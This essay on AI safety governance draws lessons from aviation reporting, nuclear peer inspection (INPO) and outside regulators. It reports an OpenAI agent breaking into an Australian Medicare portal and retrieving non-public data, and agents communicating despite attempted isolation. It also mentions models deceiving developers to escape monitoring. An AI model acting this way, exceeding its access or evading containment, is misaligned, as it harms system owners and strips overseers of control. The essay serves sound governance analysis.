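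After Southwest Airlines failed to comply with mandatory safety orders on its Boeing 737s, it tried to escape sanctions by disclosing the violations itself, according to AviationPros' *A Twist on Advisory Circular 00-58*. The attempt failed because the disclosure scheme covers only violations the FAA does not already know about, and whistleblowers among the FAA's own employees had already reported these to the agency.

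The scheme's limit worked because people inside the regulator were willing to speak up. If nobody had, Southwest might have received its immunity. This seems a good reason to treat companies and employees differently. A mechanic who reports an error has rarely gained anything from it, while a company may have saved money for years and also controls the records. A regulator could waive the mechanic's penalty and merely reduce the company's, provided the company reports promptly and repairs the damage.

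### What AI companies must report

The laws that apply to frontier developers mostly concern serious harm, and they place the duty to report on the company rather than its staff. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most near misses would not qualify. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

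The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Here too, an incident usually counts only once it has caused harm, such as death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code that accompanies the act sets deadlines of two to 15 days, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

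In the United States, the federal government has so far relied on a warning. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, the officials deciding how the government handles advanced AI, told companies in October 2026 that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, would build a system to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and similar problems. The group did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting. A company that reports to this system will be admitting its failures to officials who have threatened it. Pilots would have been in a similar position under the FAA's original scheme, but they were promised immunity.

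### The Medicare portal

The clearest example so far of what happens without a working reporting channel comes from Australia. Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent running without a public model's usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of official emails and messages to reconstruct what followed. The agent retrieved non-public data, read parts of internal program files and left a small test file on the server. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reported that the data were aggregate statistics with no personal information, and that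 the portal was one of at least four Australian government sites that OpenAI's agents had accessed.

OpenAI found the breach on 11 August, during a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. It did not tell the Australian government for another month. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September, about a week before OpenAI formally informed the government.

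OpenAI emailed its warning about an unprecedented kind of break-in to a public inbox for security tips, a channel meant for routine faults, and the agency handled it as a routine fault. The email arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September, and staff saw it during a daily check the following afternoon. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

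The agent went unnoticed for 53 days, and OpenAI then took another 30 to report it. A 15-day deadline like California's, counted from discovery, would have shortened the second delay by about two weeks. No reporting duty could have shortened the first, because nobody knew there was anything to report. Aviation's system depends on a pilot or controller noticing the error, whereas an AI agent's error may be recorded only in a log that nobody has read.

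OpenAI apologised in late September, as SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reported that the company admitted at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney in October that its initial responses "fell short". Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. He said this had allowed the company to tell the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. OpenAI also said it would support mandatory disclosure. The improvement came mostly from faster detection, which a company can achieve without any new law.

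On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a Rapid Review led by the prime minister's department. It published the recommendations but not the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The third is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as well as cyber incidents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) noted that this set no rule or start date. The government announced separately that it would legislate for rapid notification and create a regulator to enforce it.

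The fourth recommendation, which is the closest to the aviation model, is that the government explore protections for those who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) compares these with Australia's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict how officials can use a voluntary disclosure against the company that made it. In October, a parliamentary committee had asked for wider protection of this kind, but the government's announcement of the new legislation did not mention it. Officials are also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by AI systems. If the offence takes effect before the protection does, company lawyers will have a strong reason to advise against disclosing anything the government has not already noticed.

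### Speaking up outside the company

A confidential reporting system does not help an employee who thinks the whole company is behaving dangerously. NASA tells users that its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is not a whistleblowing system. ASRS can alert others to a confusing chart, but it removes the names from reports, so it cannot be used to hold a particular airline to account.

Employees of AI companies have some legal protection when they report concerns. California's act protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. They may report breaches of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with power to act. The act also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other employees rely on general employment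 law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026.

Some of those who spoke publicly in September 2026 had already left their companies. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". On 14 September Bilal Chughtai, formerly of Google DeepMind, wrote that AI could kill everyone and that time to prevent this might be running out. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported both warnings.

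Both men objected to the industry's direction rather than a particular fault. No incident database could have dealt with that complaint, and laws that protect people who report specific dangers might not have covered it. Resignation attracts attention, but an employee can do it only once, and the company loses someone inclined to notice problems. It also gives outsiders little to check. A report that a named safeguard failed on a particular day is less dramatic, but an engineer elsewhere can act on it.

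### What an AI version would need

Others have already suggested that AI developers copy aviation. *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?*, a World Economic Forum article, proposed a confidential database in which AI professionals could raise concerns. In The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, Hassan Shahidi, head of the Flight Safety Foundation, said that aviation investigators try to prevent a recurrence rather than assign blame, and he thought AI companies could learn from this. Railways, hospitals and fire services have already borrowed the reporting model. An AI version would need someone to receive the reports, a definition of a reportable event, and immunity for people who report, and each is harder to arrange than it was for aviation.

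The receiver should have technical expertise, good security and no power to punish. In Australia, the government's AI safety institute is due to work alongside the new regulator, so companies may doubt that it would keep their reports secret. An independent body with its own funding would be closer to NASA's position. It would also need staff who could warn other developers within days and answer the phone at night.

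Anonymity would be much weaker in AI development. NASA can protect a reporter's identity by replacing an airport's name with "ZZZ" because thousands of crews fly similar approaches. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so a report of an agent escaping from a particular kind of test might identify the company, perhaps even the team. The organization receiving the reports could publish warnings about a type of fault without describing the event, but other engineers would learn less from them.

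The definition should cover events in which nobody was hurt. A reasonable list would include an agent entering a system without permission, a monitoring failure, and a test environment with an unintended route to the internet. The Medicare breach would count, and so would the same attempt if the portal had blocked it. Automated monitoring could flag far more events than any staff could read about, so developers would have to group repeated events and send the receiver one report for each underlying fault.

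Immunity is the hardest part to copy. The FAA can offer pilots valuable immunity because it controls their licences, but AI engineers have no such licence. They are more likely to fear dismissal, a lawsuit over a confidentiality agreement, or a reputation for slowing down their colleagues, and a regulator cannot waive any of those. The law would have to forbid employers to retaliate against someone who reports to the receiver, and override any contract that prevents such reports. Companies need a narrower protection, such as a rule that officials cannot use a prompt report as evidence against them but can still investigate by other means. Such a rule would have given OpenAI a reason to report the Medicare breach in August.

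## The case for companies inspecting one another

A confidential report can contain only what somebody noticed and chose to write down. Staff who have worked around a leaking valve for years may no longer think of it as a fault. An engineer from another plant, where the valve doesn't leak, is the person most likely to object. Peer regulation relies on such people. Under it, members of an industry inspect and put pressure on one another through a body they fund.

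The best-known example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Like the TWA crash, the accident followed a missed warning. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had struggled with the same kind of stuck valve, but nobody had made sure that the Three Mile Island crew knew about it. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the fullest defence of INPO, the political scientist Joseph Rees argues that it changed the utilities mainly by making their executives care what other executives thought of their plants.

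### Why one company's accident threatened all of them

Before 1979, many utilities saw a reactor as another way to boil water and ran it much as they ran a coal plant, which they usually kept going until something broke. A careful utility had little reason to worry about how a careless one ran its reactors.

Three Mile Island changed this. Within weeks, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, had the owners of other reactors by the same manufacturer shut them down for modifications, although none of those reactors had melted down. People living near well-run plants were also frightened, and had no easy way to tell that the plants were well run. Rees's title refers to this situation, in which the country's worst operator could ruin the business of the best.

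The utilities also shared financial liability for accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear liability, each plant must carry insurance, currently $500 million. If an accident causes more damage than that, every reactor owner must contribute to a shared pool, up to about $158 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors could owe more than $1.5 billion for an accident at another company's plant. But in 1979 the limit was $5 million per reactor, and the claims from Three Mile Island never reached the pool. Fear of the public and the regulator probably explains how quickly the utilities acted better than the pool does, though the pool has since become a good reason to keep paying for inspections.

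### How the inspections work

About every two years, a team of some twenty people spends around two weeks at a plant. INPO's permanent staff lead the visit, but many of the inspectors work for other utilities. Some are on loan to INPO for a year or two, and others join for a single visit. They watch shift changes, follow maintenance crews and sit in on training. An engineer who runs a control room in Georgia can soon tell whether operators in Illinois are investigating an alarm or just silencing it, and she also goes home with ideas for her own plant.

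INPO then turns the team's judgement into a numerical rating, where 1 is the best and 4 marks a plant in serious trouble. It does not publish the ratings, partly because its defenders think plant staff would speak less freely if it did. But when the chief executives of the member companies gather each year, INPO's president shows them how every plant scored, by name. An executive who could dismiss a regulator's fine as a business expense has to face other executives who run the same kind of plant and know that his is rated the worst.

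A bad rating also costs money, because the utilities' mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported that insurers use INPO's practices as a key reference when they decide whether to cover a reactor. If a company still does nothing, INPO can bypass the chief executive and write to the board of directors. As a last resort, it can suspend the company's membership, which would put its insurance at risk.

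The regulator thinks highly of this system. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". A former NRC official said the commission had in effect delegated some of its authority to INPO, specifically over training programmes for operations and maintenance staff.

INPO's record is harder to judge. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled its effects in 1998 and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. INPO estimates that recovering from even a simple unexpected shutdown costs the owner roughly $10 million. But the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and the utilities would have learned something from experience anyway, so a model has to separate INPO's effect from these other causes. Both INPO and the NRC also missed a large hole that acid had eaten in the steel lid of the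 reactor at Davis-Besse, the plant with the unheeded warning. When workers found the hole in 2002, only a thin inner lining was left to hold the pressure.

### Peach Bottom

On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down both working reactors at its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The commission had learned that operators were sleeping on duty in the control room. Some had also passed the time with video games and magazines.

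By Rees's account, INPO's inspectors had criticised the plant repeatedly in the preceding years and taken their concerns to the company's senior managers, who did too little about them. After the shutdown, the company's recovery plan focused on the plant and its operators. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's directors that corporate management was to blame and that the plan would not be enough. Within a few months, both the chief executive and the company's president were leaving. The regulator let the first of the two reactors restart in 1989.

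People who favour peer regulation tell this story because INPO's letter helped to remove a chief executive, which few regulators have managed. The order of events supports a narrower claim. Years of private criticism had not prompted reform, and the reactors kept running until a government agency closed them. When Pate wrote to the directors, they were already paying for replacement electricity every day and needed the NRC's permission to restart the reactors. His letter gave the criticism of management a credibility that the shutdown order could not. The directors might have dismissed such criticism from a regulator as bureaucratic meddling, but it was much harder to dismiss from a body that their own company had helped to found and that spoke for every other nuclear utility in the country.

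### The worldwide version

After Chernobyl, utilities elsewhere accepted that an accident at a plant on another continent could harm them too. In May 1989, representatives from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). It adopted much of INPO's method, sending teams drawn from other companies to visit plants, and worked through regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo. Through these visits, engineers at Soviet-built plants opened their control rooms to Westerners for the first time.

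WANO can put less pressure on a bad operator than INPO can. A French utility does not have to pay for an accident in Japan, and no single regulator or insurer backs WANO's review teams. Tokyo Electric was a member for more than twenty years before its reactors at Fukushima melted down in 2011. Members responded by agreeing to more frequent reviews, at least one every four years. WANO's main strength may be sharing information, since its partnership with INPO lets a plant in one country learn from operating problems in another.

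### Start-ups that have not joined

Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, but the companies developing new kinds of reactor are less keen. Of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only Natura Resources had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers when Camacho wrote about them in April 2026. Oklo hoped to join as early as 2026. Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. Two others said only that membership was possible, and the remaining four did not answer.

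Participation is better outside the pilot programme. INPO's supplier programme had eleven members, including TerraPower and X-energy as well as old firms such as Westinghouse, and INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies. Many of the start-ups have only designs on paper, so they have no control room to inspect yet. Some also object, fairly, that INPO developed its practices around large conventional reactors. INPO has invited newcomers onto a committee that advises it on how to adapt.

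Still, their reluctance exposes a weakness in Rees's argument. An established utility fears another company's accident because it has billions of dollars of working reactors to lose. A start-up with no reactors has much less to lose, is in more of a hurry, and has never seen the savings that persuaded the older firms. The companies with the weakest reason to join may therefore be those whose mistakes would harm the members most.

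The timing is awkward because the NRC has started to rely more on INPO. The commission is moving resources from oversight to licensing on the White House's instructions, and Nieh has justified plans for fewer inspections partly by pointing to the industry's own safety culture. That reasoning may hold for existing plants, but it does not apply to a company that has stayed out of the industry's institutions.

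### What AI developers have proposed

AI developers already have some reason to see themselves as hostages of one another. The Medicare breach involved only OpenAI's agent, but the Australian government's promised law would also bind OpenAI's competitors. But AI developers have nothing like the nuclear liability pool, so a careful developer would not automatically help pay for a careless one's accident.

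AI companies already have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* noted in July 2026 that Elon Musk's xAI was the only major frontier developer outside it. Members exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities and publish papers on safety practices, but the forum does not inspect or grade them.

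That month Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google's AI work, proposed a stronger scheme based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers, is funded by them and is supervised by the government. The AI equivalent would test the most capable models for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for deception. Independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on its board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. At first, developers would volunteer their models for up to 30 days of review before release. Once the tests were shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could sell it in the United States, whichever country it came from. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, reported that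 the body could also slow the industry down if needed.

The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI endorsed the idea within a day, and Musk called it a good starting point. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with legal power to block unsafe models. TechCentral pointed out that Hassabis did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit to its tests.

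INPO examines how people run a plant from day to day and leaves approval of the reactor's design to the government, whereas Hassabis's proposed body would examine the finished model shortly before its release. The Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach arose from OpenAI's internal work, so a review in the 30 days before release could easily have missed them. A visiting team of engineers from other developers might have asked how the test environment was sealed off and who was reading the logs.

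### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Hassabis wanted a body backed by Washington, but the companies now plan to start without that backing. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the three developers hoped to launch their own organisation by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that the name in the title was provisional and that FINRA was again the model. A draft White House order for a body with federal oversight had failed to win enough support inside the administration. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the same reporting, the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the order, and the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves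 first.

The authority would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also certify independent auditors and spell out how developers should carry out promises they have already made. The working group had discussed several people for the top posts, among them Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, was a possible scientific adviser. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

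The working group had not decided whether the authority would run tests itself or leave them to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which some members thought too small for the job. It had not settled the rules of membership either. The authority would define which models count as "frontier", and the group did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or many open-source developers. Stan noted that nobody had set out the authority's enforcement powers. Those powers matter more than the names, since without its ratings, its insurer and its letters to boards, INPO could only give advice.

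At least one news aggregator has since described the authority as launched, but the fuller reports describe it as still a plan. Meanwhile, some of the work planned for it has begun elsewhere. On 3 December, officials met six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety, including the three behind the authority. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. Unless the authority moves quickly, the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has certified them.

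### An INPO for AI

David Victor, a professor of public policy at the University of California, San Diego, thinks AI developers should copy INPO more closely. He sits on INPO's independent advisory board, so he has inside knowledge and perhaps some loyalty. In the Los Angeles Times in September 2026, he separated two jobs that people tend to lump together as regulation. One is learning about new risks and teaching companies to avoid them, and the other is setting binding rules and punishing anyone who breaks them. He thinks INPO succeeded because it concentrated on learning. He suspects that some companies resist every kind of oversight because they imagine only the punitive kind.

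Victor also thinks that inspection by people who don't know what to look for can be worse than no inspection, and in a new field most of the people who do know work for the companies. But he doubts that AI developers would lend one another engineers as utilities do, because they would fear losing key staff and trade secrets. He would instead have the inspection body hire from the many good engineers who worry about safety, and pay them well.

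This is a large departure from INPO, because the utilities of 1979 mostly held regional monopolies, and an engineer could tell a neighbouring company how to avoid a shutdown without helping a competitor. Many American reactors have sold electricity in competitive markets since the 1990s, and INPO has survived, which suggests that an established habit of sharing can withstand some competition. A permanent inspectorate would protect secrets better than inspectors drawn from rival companies, but its engineers would gradually lose touch with current work, and fewer people would bring ideas from other companies back to their own.

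Amodei has suggested embedded evaluators, outside experts who would have standing access inside an AI company to check its safety work. Victor considers their function similar to INPO's but says they lack the necessary independence. An evaluator who works inside one company also cannot compare it with the others, whereas INPO's inspectors know what a good control room looks like because they have seen dozens.

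He would start with a few large American developers and expand from there. He admits that AI companies lack two pressures that pushed the utilities to act. No accident so far has been frightening enough, and he thinks the government can no longer credibly threaten to step in if the companies do nothing. He would not wait for either, because each new developer makes agreement harder.

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) reached a compatible conclusion from a wider base in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, a University of Oxford study. They drew four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, and argued that voluntary bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum can be useful because developers have the expertise and resources. Two of their seven recommendations are for national regulators, so they were not proposing that industry do the work alone. As they note,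 voluntary bodies helped in both industries, so the study is more useful for understanding how such schemes can work than for estimating how often they succeed.

### A safety body or a cartel?

A small rival may see the same arrangement as its largest competitors agreeing on the conditions under which it can do business. In September, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, had accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reported that he wants the public and governments to find the solutions, in consultation with industry.

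Gomez has a commercial interest, but so do the companies he criticises. A month of testing costs a developer with few products proportionately more than it costs Google. Whoever defines a "frontier" model also decides who pays for the tests and, under Hassabis's plan, who may sell in America. Hassabis's exemption for start-ups answers part of the objection, as would a board on which the largest developers could not outvote everyone else. In November, Cohere joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing a declaration committing them to common technical standards and some independent testing, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Governments also signed it, which fits Gomez's objection to companies writing the rules by themselves.

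The legal dispute began in September, when Amodei asked the American government for "a narrow waiver" from antitrust law so that competitors could hold certain conversations about safety and coordinate a slower pace of development. A few days later Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought they were asking for barriers against new competitors. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* noted that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. His opinion still matters because by October he was leading the law enforcement committee of the federal AI task force, as CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reported, and because Law360's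 *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* shows the administration taking a similar position.

OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, replied that the three companies had been discussing safety for several weeks and did not need a waiver to do so. Several antitrust experts agreed that existing law allows some cooperation against catastrophic risks. They pointed to an earlier statement by the American authorities that companies may share information about cybersecurity.

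The two sides are partly talking about different activities. If OpenAI tells Google how its agents escaped from a test, neither company has to charge more or sell less, and customers of both are safer. An agreement to delay new models might still be the right thing to do, but it is much closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent, because competitors would jointly hold back a product. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether the law should treat such an agreement as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection.

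A body modelled on INPO could do most of its work without an answer to the legal question. Its inspectors would examine how a developer runs its tests, grade what they found and take a bad result to the company's board, which would decide whether to delay a model. Hassabis's version would have the power to slow the whole industry, so it would need either a clear exemption or a government that ordered the slowdown itself.

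## The case for an outside authority that can say no

INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant for years, but it took the federal regulator, the NRC, to shut it down. People who want an outside authority see this as the main lesson.

Staff, competitors and confidential reports can all reveal a fault, but a company in a hurry can still decide to leave it unfixed. Somebody who doesn't share the company's deadlines therefore needs the power to refuse permission. In the older industries this may be an inspector with an office at the plant, or an official who has to accept the operator's argument before work begins. Aviation also has accident investigators, who can show the regulator what to forbid but have no power to forbid it themselves.

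### Separating the regulator from the promoter

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission both encouraged private companies to build nuclear power stations and decided whether those stations were safe enough to run. These jobs conflicted, because any expensive safety requirement made it harder to encourage building. By the early 1970s, critics, including some of the government's own reactor scientists, thought the commission was playing down doubts about whether emergency cooling systems would work. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. Licensing and inspection went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975, while research and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

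Governments have usually waited for a disaster before separating an industry's safety regulator from the officials who promote the industry or collect revenue from it. The American agency that policed offshore drilling also collected the government's royalties from it until 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 people. Japan's nuclear safety agency was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and remained so until after the meltdowns at Fukushima.

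A separate regulator still needs to know what happens at a plant day to day. In the late 1970s the NRC began stationing resident inspectors at nuclear plants, each working full time at one site, and it expanded the programme after Three Mile Island. Federal rules require the company to give inspectors an office and, once they have met the security and radiation requirements, the same immediate access as regular employees. Staff may not warn their colleagues that an inspector is coming. Inspectors can read the control room log, watch a repair at midnight or sit in on the morning meeting. If the plant manager dismisses a serious problem, an inspector can take it to the NRC's regional office, and the commission can order a shutdown. The NRC normally moves inspectors to another site after seven years at most, to keep them from growing too close to the people they inspect.

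These arrangements did not prevent the near-disaster at Davis-Besse, where acid ate a hole in the reactor's lid. In autumn 2001 NRC staff suspected dangerous cracking there and drafted an order to close the plant by the end of the year. The owner wanted to wait for its planned refuelling stop in the spring, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. Workers found the hole a few weeks later. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had made its decision largely to limit the owner's financial losses. The NRC had operated for a quarter of a century without any duty to promote nuclear power, but its officials knew what a shutdown would cost, whereas an accident was only a possibility.

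AI has since added to the pressure on nuclear regulators. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argued in 2025 that governments were using AI's demand for electricity to justify faster licensing and weaker nuclear safety standards. In May that year, President Trump had ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider the model behind its radiation limits. AI Now also objected to plans to use AI to help write licensing documents. Faster decisions are not necessarily worse, so AI Now's argument is a warning about what may happen. But it suggests that legal independence may not protect a regulator when the government itself wants faster decisions.

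### Evaluators inside AI companies

Dario Amodei's embedded evaluators are the closest AI equivalent to resident inspectors. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to accepting them, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged OpenAI would do the same. Amodei returned to the idea on 30 November in an outline for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that he wanted the evaluators to have "employee-like access", nearly the same access that the NRC's rules give its inspectors.

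At an AI company, such access would have to cover much more than the finished model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists the inner workings of models, training processes, interviews with staff, and records of the company's decisions and of how it divides its computing power. An evaluator with this access could check whether anyone was reading the logs of a test, and whether managers had overruled an engineer who wanted to stop it. She could not check either by questioning the model through the interface customers use.

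An outside evaluator would also need someone with authority to turn to when a company gives her a bad answer. An NRC inspector has the commission's backing, but an evaluator invited by a company may have only a contract, which the company could decline to renew. Amodei's outline addresses this by giving the government authority to block models that fail independent safety tests. He would also require a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help develop its successor. He said Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

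Some members of Congress would go further. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wanted a law requiring every company to accept independent monitors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives. The bill would have government evaluators work inside the companies and test models before anyone used them, even internally. Representative Greg Casar thinks all such schemes miss the point and has proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

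### Piper Alpha and the safety case

A resident inspector can watch what a company does but may still miss a danger nobody has thought of. Britain tried to address this in its offshore oil industry by requiring each operator to explain, before it could operate, why its platform would be safe for the people on it.

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and closed the opening with a metal plate. They had not put the valve back when their shift ended. That night the other pump failed. The platform had a system of written permits to prevent such accidents, but the new shift did not know that the valve was missing and started the first pump. Gas escaped and exploded. Neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil, which fed the fire, and 167 men died.

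Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, reported in November 1990. A government inspector had visited Piper Alpha the month before the disaster without finding the weakness in the permit system, and Cullen thought such visits were too superficial to test how the company managed safety. The inspectors worked for the Department of Energy, which also had an interest in oil production. Cullen recommended giving responsibility for offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's general safety regulator, and the government did so in 1991.

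He also wanted to move away from prescriptive rules, which tell a company what equipment to install. Piper had pumps to supply water in a fire, but the crew had switched them to manual starting to protect divers, and nobody could reach them once the fire began. An inspector who checked only that the pumps were installed would have missed this problem.

The 1992 regulations required each operator to write a safety case identifying the accidents that could kill many people, describing how it would prevent or contain them, and giving evidence that the measures would work. The operator had to reduce the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. The regulator could refuse to accept the case, and without acceptance the platform could not operate. Breaking no rule was no longer a sufficient defence, because the operator had to show that its own installation was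 safe enough.

### The Nimrod's paperwork

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight. All 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct, a danger that had been in the design for decades.

The Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft with the Ministry of Defence over the previous few years. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who reviewed the accident, reported in 2009 that a competent safety case would have found the danger. The people working on this one assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, and they treated the exercise as documenting what they already believed. BAE left over 40 per cent of the hazards it had identified unresolved, and did not make this clear when it presented the work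 as finished. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading the reports.

Haddon-Cave still thought safety cases were useful. He wanted them to be called "risk cases", so that writers would look for dangers rather than try to prove there were none, and he wanted them short enough for the people flying and repairing the aircraft to read. He also criticised the ministry for leaving safety to officials who had budgets and schedules to meet. Britain set up a separate military aviation regulator the following year. Nobody who handled the Nimrod safety case had much reason to send it back, and the two accidents together suggest that a safety case is only reliable if a critical reader has reviewed it.

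### A safety case for a model

In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out four arguments an AI developer could make for a model's safety. The simplest is that the model is not capable of causing a catastrophe. If the model is capable of causing one, the developer can argue that its safeguards would stop the model, or that the model would behave well even without them. For a very advanced system, the developer might rely on the judgement of other AI systems it has good reason to trust.

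Companies have already found abilities in their models that rule out some of these arguments. OpenAI has confirmed that Astra is capable of serious hacking, so its argument has to rely mainly on safeguards. The Hugging Face attack showed how an argument based on safeguards can fail. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from one another, but they communicated anyway.

A safety case for training would be harder to write than one for release, because a developer cannot say in advance exactly what a model will be able to do, whereas the designer of an oil platform can show the regulator where the gas will flow before construction starts. The case would therefore have to concentrate on how often the company tests the unfinished model, what result would make it stop training, and how it keeps the model from reaching the internet. The regulator would have to approve the case in stages, and at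 each stage the company could be tempted to argue, as the Nimrod's engineers did, that nothing went wrong last time.

Brundage and colleagues propose auditors who could challenge such claims. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside checking of a developer's claims, systems and practices, with secure access to confidential information. They describe four levels of assurance:

- The first level is the best of current practice. Auditors examine particular systems and still depend heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI generally.
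- The second gives auditors more confidential information and has them look at the company as a whole. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- At the third, auditors take still less on trust and examine more of the company's systems and decisions. Nobody yet has the technical or organisational means to do this.
- The fourth, also not yet possible, would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company.

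This scale would have been useful to the Ministry of Defence, which received an independent endorsement without knowing how little checking it was based on. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. For example, if a company gave a model new tools, it might lose its clean audit until someone had checked the model again. Some contributors work for groups that already test models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have a professional interest in the idea. But Brundage and colleagues admit that the most convincing audits are not yet possible, and that a company could still deceive its auditor in the ones that are.

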